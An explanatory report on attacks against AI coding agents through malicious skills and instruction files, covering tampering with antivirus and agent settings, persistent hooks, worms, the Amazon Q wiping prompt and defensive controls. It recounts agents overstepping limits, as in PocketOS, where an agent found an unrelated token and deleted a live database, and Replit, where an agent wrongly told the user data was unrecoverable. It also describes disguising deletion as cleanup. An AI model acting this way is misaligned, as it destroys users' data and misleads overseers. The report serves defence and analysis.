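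ClawSwarm is harder to classify. The security audit in ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* finds that the skill openly connects an agent to an outside network, where the agent can claim and submit tasks. The skill has the agent check in every 30 minutes and follow instructions that the network's operator can change at any time. The audit advises users to treat those instructions as untrusted and to require approval before the agent takes on tasks or does anything involving money.

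An agent that follows that schedule all day checks in 48 times, and its owner pays for the model's work each time. This isn't theft if the user understands and agrees to it, but someone who installs the skill without reading it may end up paying for work that benefits strangers. The processor would be almost idle between check-ins, so the signs that reveal a miner would be missing.

ClawHub's audit, *ClawSwarm Agent Wallet*, warns that the companion wallet skill's example code prints a wallet's private key on the screen and saves it unencrypted to disk. The audit treats this as unsafe handling in a skill with a coherent purpose, and recommends using only disposable or test wallets unless the user changes the code.

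## Disabling security software and the agent's own safeguards

A password stealer or a mining program has to get past whatever protects the machine, so an attacker may try to switch that protection off first. The machine's own safeguards include antivirus software, the firewall, system logs and checks on downloaded programs. The agent's safeguards are its approval settings, its sandbox and the list of commands it may run without asking. An administrator controls most of the machine's safeguards, but many of the agent's are text files that the user's account can edit.

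| Safeguard | Who can normally change it | What stands in an agent's way |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus on a home Windows PC | An administrator, through the Windows Security app | Tamper protection, on by default |
| Antivirus on a company machine | The company's security team | Tamper protection and central management |
| Firewall and system logs | An administrator | A password or approval prompt, and any company policy |
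| Checks on downloaded programs | Often the user, for a single program; an administrator, for the whole machine | The user's caution, and any company policy |
| Agent settings for one project | Anyone who can change the project's files | The agent program's checks on edits and on untrusted folders |
| Agent settings for one user | The user's account, without a password | The agent program's checks on edits, and any sandbox |
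| Agent settings managed by a company | The company's administrators | The agent program ignores conflicting values in other files |

### Antivirus, firewalls and logs

Windows comes with an antivirus program called Microsoft Defender. A feature called tamper protection locks the program's main settings. According to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, these include real-time scanning, behaviour monitoring, updates and automatic action against threats.

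Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* explains that on a home PC, an administrator can still change the locked settings in the Windows Security app, but other apps can't change them. A coding agent's shell commands should therefore fail to change them even if the agent has administrator rights. Microsoft warns that a blocked change can appear to succeed, so an agent might wrongly report that it had turned off the antivirus. An attacker would be more likely to succeed by having the agent ask the user to turn off the protection in the app, much as ClawHavoc persuaded people to install a fake prerequisite.

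In companies that use Defender for Endpoint, the business version, individual users can't turn off tamper protection. Tampering attempts also alert the security team. Microsoft says such attempts typically indicate a larger attack, so an attempt may only draw attention to the rest of the attack.

Tamper protection locks the list of exclusions (files and folders that the antivirus skips) only on some company-managed devices. On other machines, someone with administrator rights may be able to add an exclusion while the antivirus still appears to be fully on. Tamper protection also doesn't cover other companies' antivirus products, which need their own protections. Microsoft doesn't include the firewall or system logs in its list of protected settings, so they depend mainly on ordinary administrator rights and company policy.

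On a Mac, Defender is fully protected from tampering only if a company manages the machine and System Integrity Protection is on. This Apple feature stops even administrators from changing core parts of the system. Microsoft says that unless both are in place, a local administrator can still tamper with some of the protections.

An agent running under an ordinary account is therefore unlikely to switch off protected antivirus software on a managed machine. The risk is higher on a personal laptop where the user is an administrator and approves whatever the agent proposes.

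### The agent's own settings

A sentence in an instruction file can't directly change what an agent is allowed to do. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so adding a line to CLAUDE.md that all commands are approved has no effect on those rules. To change them, the attacker has to get the agent, or a script it runs, to edit the settings that Claude Code reads.

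Those settings are in ordinary text files. One, in the user's home folder, applies to every project. Two more are in the project folder, one for the whole team and one for the individual user. Changing these files normally requires no administrator rights or password, and Anthropic says Claude Code applies most changes without a restart. If an attacker gets a command added to the approved list, the agent might be able to run it a moment later.

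Companies can prevent much of this with managed settings, which take priority over all three files. For example, a company can forbid certain commands and stop its developers from turning off approval prompts.

Claude Code also gives extra protection to its settings files and other sensitive files, such as those that run whenever a shell starts. A general rule that pre-approves file edits doesn't cover them. Depending on the mode, either the user or the classifier (the second model that reviews actions in auto mode) decides whether an edit can go ahead. But in the mode that skips nearly all prompts, edits to these files go ahead without review.

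Users can weaken this protection without realising it. When Claude Code asks for permission to make one change to its settings folder, it may offer to allow all edits to that folder for the rest of the session. A user who accepts this offer when approving a harmless change also allows any harmful edits later in the session.

By default, the classifier blocks several ways of weakening the agent's safeguards, including commands that disarm a safety check, attempts to start another agent without approval or a sandbox, and attempts by Claude to operate its own interface with keystrokes. Anthropic's own classifier requests leave out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't manipulate the classifier directly. But the requests include CLAUDE.md, so an attacker who controls that file can try to influence both the agent and the classifier.

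Scripts are harder to check than direct edits because the permission check may cover only the command that starts a script, not every file the script will change. A sandbox can stop the script from writing to the settings files if those files are outside the area where the sandbox allows writes.

On Linux and macOS, Anthropic's Claude Code also will not start with administrator rights in the mode that skips nearly all prompts, unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox.

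### Why agents accept these steps

Developers often have good reasons to loosen a protection. Antivirus software can slow down a build or quarantine a harmless test file, a firewall can block a local server, and a sandbox can stop a package from downloading. A troubleshooting guide may well suggest disabling or loosening the protection to see whether the problem goes away, and an attacker can give the same advice.

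Guo and colleagues observe that malicious skills can present harmful actions as progress on the user's task. For instance, a skill can describe reading credentials as setting up a login, or running an unknown command as starting a helper program. An attacker could similarly describe turning off a protection as fixing a compatibility problem.

*Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Code ran an attack while trying to fix an error. The researchers had hidden the attack in a DNS record, part of the system that matches website names to network addresses, so the project itself contained no malicious code. The test wasn't about disabling protections, but it suggests that an attacker can use an error message to make a dangerous step look necessary.

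Yang and colleagues found a 90.4% compliance rate for defense evasion commands, which fits this explanation. The rate mostly measures what agents said they would do, so it is better evidence that they treat these requests as ordinary than that they can carry them out.

### What disabling a protection gains the attacker

Turning off antivirus software does nothing for an attacker by itself, which may explain why the Snyk team saw no immediate benefit to skill authors from disabling security measures. The benefit could come later, when the attacker installs a program that the antivirus would have blocked.

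Disabling security software helps some attacks more than others. If the agent itself reads a private key and uploads it, there may be no malicious program for the antivirus to detect, so turning it off adds little. It matters much more when the attack uses known malware such as Atomic Stealer. It could also help an attacker encrypt files, since security software may otherwise stop the encryption partway through. Deleting logs makes it harder for the victim to work out what the attacker took or changed, but doesn't make the theft or deletion itself more damaging.

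Loosening the agent's settings can help an attacker with any kind of attack. Normally, each harmful command has to get past the approval check, but if the attacker turns the check off, later commands run without approval. In the Forever Security case, Codex changed its own settings before it tried to install the malicious package.

Trying to disable these protections is also risky for the attacker, because it may raise an alert before any harm is done. An attacker who needs only one quick upload to steal data may be better off leaving them on.

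Published skills provide little evidence of how common this is. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills and classified fifteen as seeking higher permissions and only one as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. These counts probably miss some cases, because a skill that turned off antivirus software and then installed a password stealer could have been classified as malware delivery.

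### Settings that outlast the skill

The setup script of the project-init skill in MalSkillBench writes a hook into Claude Code's settings that fetches and runs the attacker's code whenever a new session starts. Guo and colleagues point out that the hook keeps running even if the user never uses the skill again. Deleting the skill wouldn't remove the hook, because it is in a separate file.

A hook is more reliable for an attacker than a malicious line in CLAUDE.md because Claude Code runs the hook automatically, without the model deciding whether to run it. A cautious model might refuse to install the hook, but its caution offers no protection once the hook is installed.

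If the hook is in a project's settings file, it affects sessions in that project, and it can spread to colleagues if someone commits the file to the shared repository. If it is in the user's own settings file, it affects every project on the machine.

Attackers have used agent settings this way on a much larger scale. In May 2026, a worm (malware that copies itself to new victims) called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through npm and PyPI packages. VentureBeat reports that it added itself to Claude Code's session-start settings and to the tasks that Visual Studio Code runs when someone opens a folder. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* warns that uninstalling the infected package doesn't remove these additions, which keep running the worm until someone deletes them. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* advises victims to check both programs' settings files, and to disable any unauthorised background services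 before replacing their credentials.

A related worm, Hades, no longer needed the victim to install a package. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) explains that the worm used a stolen GitHub token to add settings files to every repository the token's owner could change. When another developer opened one of those repositories in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or Visual Studio Code, the files could start a program that stole credentials. Some of the files did so without a prompt. The campaign reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June 2026.

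SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that Miasma, another worm in the same family, set up seven configuration files to start the same malicious program. Three of them belonged to package managers, which install software, so a developer who checked only the agent's settings would have missed them.

These worms show that attackers already see agent settings as a way to keep access, and a malicious skill could make the same changes. But the worms spread through stolen tokens and malicious packages, so they aren't evidence that agents often obey malicious instruction files.

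### How vendors have responded

Vendors have made it harder for an agent or a downloaded project to loosen the agent's settings. One of the first major fixes was for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw, disclosed on 12 August 2025, that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on the user's machine. The attack used Copilot's ability to edit a project's Visual Studio Code settings without the user's approval.

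According to HEAL Security, researchers had reported the flaw on 29 June, and Microsoft was already tracking it. After the August fix, an agent needed the user's explicit approval to change security-related settings.

In September 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that Visual Studio Code users could choose which files an agent must ask before editing, and that organisations could turn off auto-approval for terminal commands. The same release also added support for AGENTS.md, which gave project authors a new way to direct the agent. On 11 November, Microsoft fixed another flaw in Copilot and Visual Studio Code, which it classes as a security feature bypass (Microsoft, *CVE-2025-62453 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, 2025).

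Anthropic closed a more direct route in Claude Code. Before version 2.1.257, a project's own settings file could start a session in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. Claude Code now ignores that setting in project files and accepts it only from the user, the company or the command that starts the session. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Claude Code's editor extension had reached version 2.1.312 by 29 October 2026, so the change was in place by then.

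Anthropic also delays some project settings until the user trusts the folder. Rules that allow commands take effect only then, but rules that forbid them apply immediately. This helps when someone opens an unfamiliar repository, though not if they trust it without checking.

None of these fixes helps much if the user has, for convenience, already turned off approval. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, tested Codex in a mode designed for automated work, which runs commands without asking. An AGENTS.md file told Codex to copy the user's cloud credentials before every task. When the user asked it only to say hello, Codex copied the credentials before replying.

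The test didn't send the credentials anywhere, and network access is off by default in that mode, so an attacker would still have needed a way to retrieve the copy. Codex now refuses this instruction. Waizman argues that the underlying problem remains, because Codex's safeguards still depend on the mode, and recommends never using the automated mode on a repository someone else wrote.

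## Deletion, encryption and other destructive commands

An agent that can edit a user's files can usually delete them too. If the machine holds a login for a database or cloud account, the damage can spread well beyond that machine. How much the victim loses depends mostly on whether there is another copy the agent can't reach.

### Kinds of destruction and how to undo them

| What the attack hits | How the owner can get it back | What makes the loss permanent |
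|---|---|---|
| Local files | From a backup or a shared repository | The only copy was on the machine |
| Version history | From a colleague's copy of the repository | Nobody else has a copy |
| Databases | From a backup, without any changes made since | The backups are missing or very old |
| Cloud servers, storage and accounts | By rebuilding them from saved settings and restoring the data | Nobody saved the settings, or the data had no other copy |
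| Backups | From a second copy kept separately | One login can delete every copy |

Shell commands normally delete a file without moving it to the Recycle Bin or Trash. If a cloud service syncs the folder, it may delete its copy too, though many of these services keep deleted files for a few weeks.

Git, the most common version control system, normally gives every developer a full copy of the project's history. An agent with the right permissions can overwrite the history on the server, but a colleague can usually restore it from their own copy. Git can't restore changes that the developer never committed, so uncommitted work may be at greater risk than committed work.

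Databases are harder to restore because they change constantly, and last night's backup won't contain today's orders. Altering records can do more harm than deleting them. People notice an empty database at once, but they might use wrong prices for weeks while each new backup copies the errors.

A company can often rebuild deleted cloud servers quickly if it keeps their settings in files. Rebuilding takes longer if the attacker has also deleted the accounts of the staff who would do the work.

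### Encryption for ransom

Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can sell the victim the key. To a victim without the key or a backup, an encrypted file is as useless as a deleted one. But the attacker can reverse the encryption, which gives the victim a reason to pay.

A skill can deliver ransomware by having the agent download a finished program, as ClawHavoc did with its password stealer, or by including the encryption code in a script. An attacker could also ask the agent in prose to encrypt the files with ordinary tools, but this is less dependable because the agent may refuse or stop halfway. The agent's session record may contain the encryption key, so keeping that record could help a victim recover the files.

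Guo and colleagues built ransomware skills with malicious code, and nearly all of them showed some sign of working in a sandbox. But attackers don't seem to publish many. At most nine of the 703 published skills in the study could be classed as ransomware, although some of those classed as malware delivery could also have installed ransomware.

Encrypting a developer's laptop may not give the attacker much leverage. A developer whose code is also on GitHub has little reason to pay to recover the copy on the laptop, while a company that has lost its only customer database might pay a lot. Attackers can also threaten to publish stolen data, which works even on victims with perfect backups. This requires only theft, which is harder to notice than encrypting files and leaves the machine working.

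### The wiping prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant extension for Visual Studio Code, that contained a prompt telling it to wipe the user's machine. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident.

The attacker began with the system that builds the extension. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that an outsider could submit a code change that ran during an automatic build and extracted the project's access token from memory. The token should have had narrow permissions, but AWS says it let the attacker add code to the project. Amazon's release process then included that code automatically.

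JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes the code added to the extension as a function that started Amazon Q's command-line tool with a malicious prompt. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt directed the assistant to delete local files, cloud storage, cloud servers and user accounts. The prompt also directed it to keep running until it had finished.

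According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the attacker submitted the proposed change on 13 July, and Amazon released the compromised version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. Accounts differ on how long that version stayed current. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), Amazon heard about the problem on 23 July and released a clean version the next day, about a week after the compromised release. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted by The Stack, says the compromised version was current for roughly two days.

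It is also unclear how many people received the compromised version. News reports mention more than 964,000 installs, but that is the total across all versions since the extension first appeared.

Amazon says no customer resources were affected, because a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. The hacker told 404 Media that they made the error deliberately and wanted to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security.

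Quinn doubts that Amazon could know this, because the prompt told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the user's machine, where Amazon wouldn't see them. His objection is weaker if the code couldn't run at all, since Amazon could determine that from the code alone. But The Stack reports that the faulty prompt "could be seen executing on customer endpoints", which seems to conflict with Amazon's account. Perhaps the assistant started on some machines and failed before it deleted anything. None of these accounts identifies anyone who lost data.

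The incident shows that an attacker can get a destructive prompt into a trusted product, but not whether the model would have followed it. The attacker didn't need an instruction file because, as in the Nx compromise, the attacker's code was already on the machine and used the agent as a tool. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury told The Stack that an attacker with the same access could have put a backdoor on every machine that used the affected tools.

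### Accidental deletions

Agents have also deleted important data by accident, which shows that some already have the permissions needed to carry out a destructive instruction.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change, but the freeze was only an instruction. The agent also had access to the live database during development, and using a separate test copy instead would have limited the damage.

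The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the rollback had worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit afterwards began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

A better-documented case from 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token that would allow this and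 found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

Several limits were missing. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens were available but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The backups PocketOS could see disappeared along with the data.

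PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy. Its customers had no record of bookings for the people arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, which presumably made the recovery possible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

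The agent had instructions not to run irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted this rule and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own reasons may not be accurate, but the case shows that a written rule protects a database less reliably than a token without permission to delete it.

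Another victim recovered less. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of it.

Local files are at risk too. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A command that seems to empty a temporary folder can follow such a link and delete the original files elsewhere.

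### Why accidents don't give an attack rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody knows how many agent sessions produced these cases, so the count doesn't show how often such damage occurs. Cyera also sells data security products. Dramatic losses are more likely to become public than minor ones, such as a deleted folder that someone quickly restores.

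Even a reliable accident rate wouldn't measure how often attacks succeed. In an accident, the agent makes a mistake while working on a real request, so there may be nothing suspicious for the model to refuse. For an attack to work, the attacker has to get a file onto the machine, the agent has to load it, and the model has to follow its instructions. But an attacker can choose a valuable target and try many times. Attacks could therefore be rarer than accidents but do more damage when they succeed.

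A model that gets better at ignoring strangers' instructions doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes of its own, or vice versa. It may still confuse a test database with a live one, for example. An access token without permission to delete the live database helps in both cases.

### What holds attackers back

An instruction to erase the whole disk has few innocent explanations, and a model can recognise the danger without knowing who wrote it. Of the two agents that Yang and colleagues tested, one refused such an instruction, but both agreed to run destructive commands more often than not.

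Deletion also earns the attacker nothing unless someone pays a ransom, whereas stolen keys can be sold or used. The lack of profit matters less to a saboteur or to someone seeking attention, as the Amazon Q hacker apparently was.

Victims are likely to notice destructive commands quickly. The Paperclip skills stole credentials for three weeks before anyone had them removed, partly because the victims' machines kept working. If a popular skill started erasing projects, its first victims would probably complain within hours, and the registry could remove it before many other people had used it. A thief might wipe a machine afterwards to destroy evidence, but the owner would then know that something had happened.

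### Deletion presented as cleanup

Developers routinely delete old builds and test databases and shut down unused cloud servers. An agent that refused all of these requests would be of little use, so an attacker has good reason to present a harmful deletion as cleanup.

The Amazon Q prompt crudely disguised deletion as cleanup. It told the agent that its goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and then named files and cloud resources to delete, so a careful model could still have recognised the attack. A narrower instruction, such as to remove unused storage, would be much harder to judge.

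To judge whether a destructive command would cause harm, a model would need to find out what the affected storage contains, whether another copy exists and whether the user wants to keep the data. The command usually includes none of this information. A folder called "old" might contain unwanted files or the only copy of last year's accounts. Even inspecting the folder may not reveal that another program depends on it.

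The PocketOS agent got this wrong without an attacker misleading it. If an attacker had written that the volume belonged to a test environment and was safe to delete, the agent would have had even less reason to check. Yang and colleagues found that agents were least likely to resist commands that resemble routine administration, which suggests that a modest cleanup request is more dangerous than a request to destroy everything.

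A user approving the command can have the same difficulty. The prompt may show only a folder name or a long identifier, as with the PocketOS volume, and the user may assume the agent has already checked what it refers to.

### The same instruction on three machines

Suppose a skill contains an instruction to "reset the environment" by deleting all project files and any cloud resources the agent can reach. The agent carries it out at 4 p.m. on a Saturday, with no sandbox to stop it. The figures below are invented to show how the losses differ.

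The first machine is a laptop with no cloud credentials. A backup service copies its files every midnight and keeps old versions that the laptop has no permission to delete. The developer last uploaded code to GitHub at noon. The deletion destroys four hours of code and any other changes made since midnight. Restoring everything else takes the rest of the day.

The second laptop has the same backups, but it also holds a token for the live database of an online shop that takes 200 orders a day. A command that uses the token can delete the database and the hosting company's daily backups. The only separate copy dates from the previous Sunday at 4 p.m., so the shop loses six days of orders, or about 1,200. It also has to stop selling until someone restores the database. If the shop had made a separate copy every midnight, it would have lost fewer than 200 orders.

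The third machine is a disposable container with a fresh copy of one project, no credentials and no access to the developer's own folders. The agent destroys whatever work it has done since the last upload, and the developer starts a new container.

| Machine | What disappears | What the owner can't restore | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with backups | Local projects | Up to four hours of code and the day's other changes | About a day |
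| Laptop with production credentials | Local projects, the live database and its daily backups | The same local work and about 1,200 orders | Days or weeks, with customers affected |
| Disposable container | One copy of one project | The agent's work since the last upload | Minutes |

The shop might rebuild some of its orders from payment records, as PocketOS's customers did with their bookings. The container limits the loss only while it stays isolated. If the developer gives the container the shop's database token for a quick test, the same instruction can delete the shop's orders from inside the container too.

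## Controls outside the model: approval, sandboxes, credentials and scanners

The disposable container limited the damage even though the agent followed the instruction. Controls outside the model can protect a user when the model doesn't refuse. A scanner examines a skill before anyone installs it. An approval step checks a command before it runs, a sandbox restricts the command while it runs, and credential isolation limits what the command can open. Each control has only part of the information needed to recognise an attack. Someone approving a command, for example, often can't see which file it came from.

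### What agents ask about

In Manual mode, Claude Code decides whether to ask for approval based on the type of action. Codex asks mainly when an action would go beyond its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026 Codex by default edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. Codex might therefore delete a developer's uncommitted work without asking, but it should ask before trying to upload a key.

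Codex also asks for approval before using a connected service's tool if the tool's developer has labelled it destructive. This helps only if the developer labelled it correctly.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three groups, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. File reads, file searches and anything the user has specifically allowed run without review. Edits inside the project also run without review, because the user can check and undo them through version control. A classifier reviews the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

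Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost any program to run, such as a blanket approval for Python commands. A rule like that let the presentation skill upload its "backup" in the test by Schmotz and colleagues. In auto mode, the classifier would review the command but might still miss the theft, because a command that runs a backup script looks ordinary if the classifier can't see the script.

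The classifier has more than twenty blocking rules, which cover sending internal data outside, deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logs, searching for usable credentials and changing the agent's own permissions. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Codex has an optional equivalent called auto-review, in which a second agent judges the requests that would otherwise go to the user. It checks for similar dangers. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no review.

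### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users seem to push back when a request gives them something to think about.

Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

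The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on their own machines. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout, but people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

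Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all of them, and Anthropic says 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. For these people, the classifier is a clear improvement, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who carefully reads every command.

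The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Instruction files could make this mistake more likely, because a user who pastes in an installation prompt has agreed to the installation, perhaps without knowing what it involves.

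The safety company Apollo Research later tested auto mode with attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response.

Another test compared agents with and without a reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.8% when it used auto-review. Against Anthropic's models, 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer and none with auto mode. The reviewer therefore made a large difference in Codex, while the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without one. Some attacks reached the agents in text returned by tools and others in browser tasks that relied on screenshots, so the results may not apply to a project file that an agent has good reason to trust. Both companies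 have since released newer models.

### File limits and network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks any write or connection outside the permitted area, so the protection doesn't depend on recognizing malicious commands.

File limits and network limits stop different harms. An agent that can write only to the project folder can't delete the user's photos, but it may still be able to read a private key and upload it. Cutting off only the network would stop the upload but not the deletion. Anthropic therefore combines the two limits in Claude Code's sandbox. Each limit also protects the other. For example, a command without network access that can change files anywhere could alter a program that has network access.

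The table compares how Claude Code and Codex sandbox shell commands. For Claude Code, every row after the first applies only if the user has turned the sandbox on.

| | Claude Code, late 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Almost everything on the computer, including credential files | Files outside the project too, unless the user blocks them |
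| Network access | No sites at first; each new one needs approval | Off |
| Protected files inside the project | Agent settings, skills, shell startup files and some Git files | Git's own data and the agent's settings folders |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

The first row probably matters most. With its default settings, Claude Code has the classifier but no sandbox, so a harmful command that the classifier misses runs with all the user's permissions. Claude Code can also run commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, although a company can make the program exit instead.

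Even when it is on, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools, its hooks and its connections to outside services run outside it. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. The user or the classifier normally decides whether to allow this, but in the mode that skips nearly all prompts, the command runs without that decision. Companies can turn off these retries.

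Protecting these files would stop some of the attacks described earlier. For example, a sandboxed script couldn't add a hook to Claude Code's settings, as the project-init skill did. The rest of the project isn't protected, because an agent that couldn't change the code would be of little use. So a sandboxed agent can still delete the project or add something harmful to it.

Network limits are the better defence against cryptomining. They stop the agent from downloading a miner from a blocked site, and they stop a miner bundled with the skill from reaching its mining pool. The bundled miner could still waste electricity, because file and network limits don't cap processor use.

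Google's Gemini CLI asks the user before each edit and shell command in its default mode. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes several ways to isolate the tool. The strongest, gVisor, puts an extra layer between a container and the operating system, but it works only on Linux and the user has to select it. *Trusted Folders* describes a feature, off by default, that asks the user before loading a project's settings.

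Fewer people now depend on these defaults. In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that it was moving to a new agent, Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI stopped working for individual Google accounts on 18 June, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, but companies with a licence and people with a paid access key can still use it.

A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole agent, including the file tools and hooks that Claude Code's own sandbox leaves out. Some products then skip approval prompts. Docker's sandbox, for example, runs Gemini CLI without them by default and doesn't load the user's personal settings from the host machine.

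This is a sensible exchange if the container holds nothing valuable. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside a container that has unrestricted access, including the Codex login. Anthropic adds that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read. If the container shares the project folder with the host, the agent can also change code that the developer later runs outside the container.

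### Keeping credentials out of reach

Users can keep an agent from leaking a key by preventing it from reading the key. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let users block access to chosen files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so private keys stay readable in the sandbox unless the user lists them. Its sandbox rules that block files also cover only sandboxed shell commands, and the agent's own file-reading tool needs a separate rule. In Codex, users can make particular files unreadable while the agent continues to edit the project.

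Blocking a credential can prevent the agent from doing its work, such as publishing code to GitHub, which requires a GitHub token. Claude Code can instead give commands a placeholder. When a command sends a request to an approved site, a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token. A malicious script that sent the placeholder to another server would give the attacker nothing useful. On a Mac, this works for credentials stored in environment variables (named values that programs can read), while credentials stored in files are blocked entirely.

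Even if a token is hidden from the agent, the agent can still use it to do harm at the site it belongs to, such as deleting a repository if the token permits that. Users therefore also need to limit what each token can do, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes a project's secrets available only during setup, when it can use them and the network to install software. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access by default. An instruction file that the agent reads later can't expose those secrets, but a malicious package that runs during setup might, because it can access both the secrets and the network.

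Short-lived credentials mainly protect against someone who steals them and tries to use them later. A token that expired after an hour would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took seconds.

### What scanners find

Guo and colleagues tested twelve scanner configurations on the skills in MalSkillBench. A scanner from the software monitoring company Sentry did best overall when it used a language model. It found 98.4% of the 3,944 malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 popular skills that the researchers treated as harmless. VirusTotal found 21.6% of the malicious skills and flagged only four of the harmless ones.

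Scanners that use a language model can compare a skill's instructions with its code and check whether both fit the skill's purpose. They find more attacks, but they also flag many legitimate skills that install helpers or request access tokens. VirusTotal looks for more definite evidence, such as a known malicious program, and many of the test skills contained no such evidence.

In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, Sentry's scanner found 97.6% of the prose attacks, which doesn't support the claim in their paper's summary that the best scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. Other tools did find a much smaller share of prose attacks than of code attacks. For example, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of code attacks and 74.8% of prose attacks.

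VirusTotal did much better on the 703 skills that attackers had published, detecting 87.9% of them. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered conventional malware, which made up most of the 703, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials themselves. A company could reasonably use VirusTotal to look for another ClawHavoc, but a clean result is little evidence that a skill doesn't ask the agent to steal credentials.

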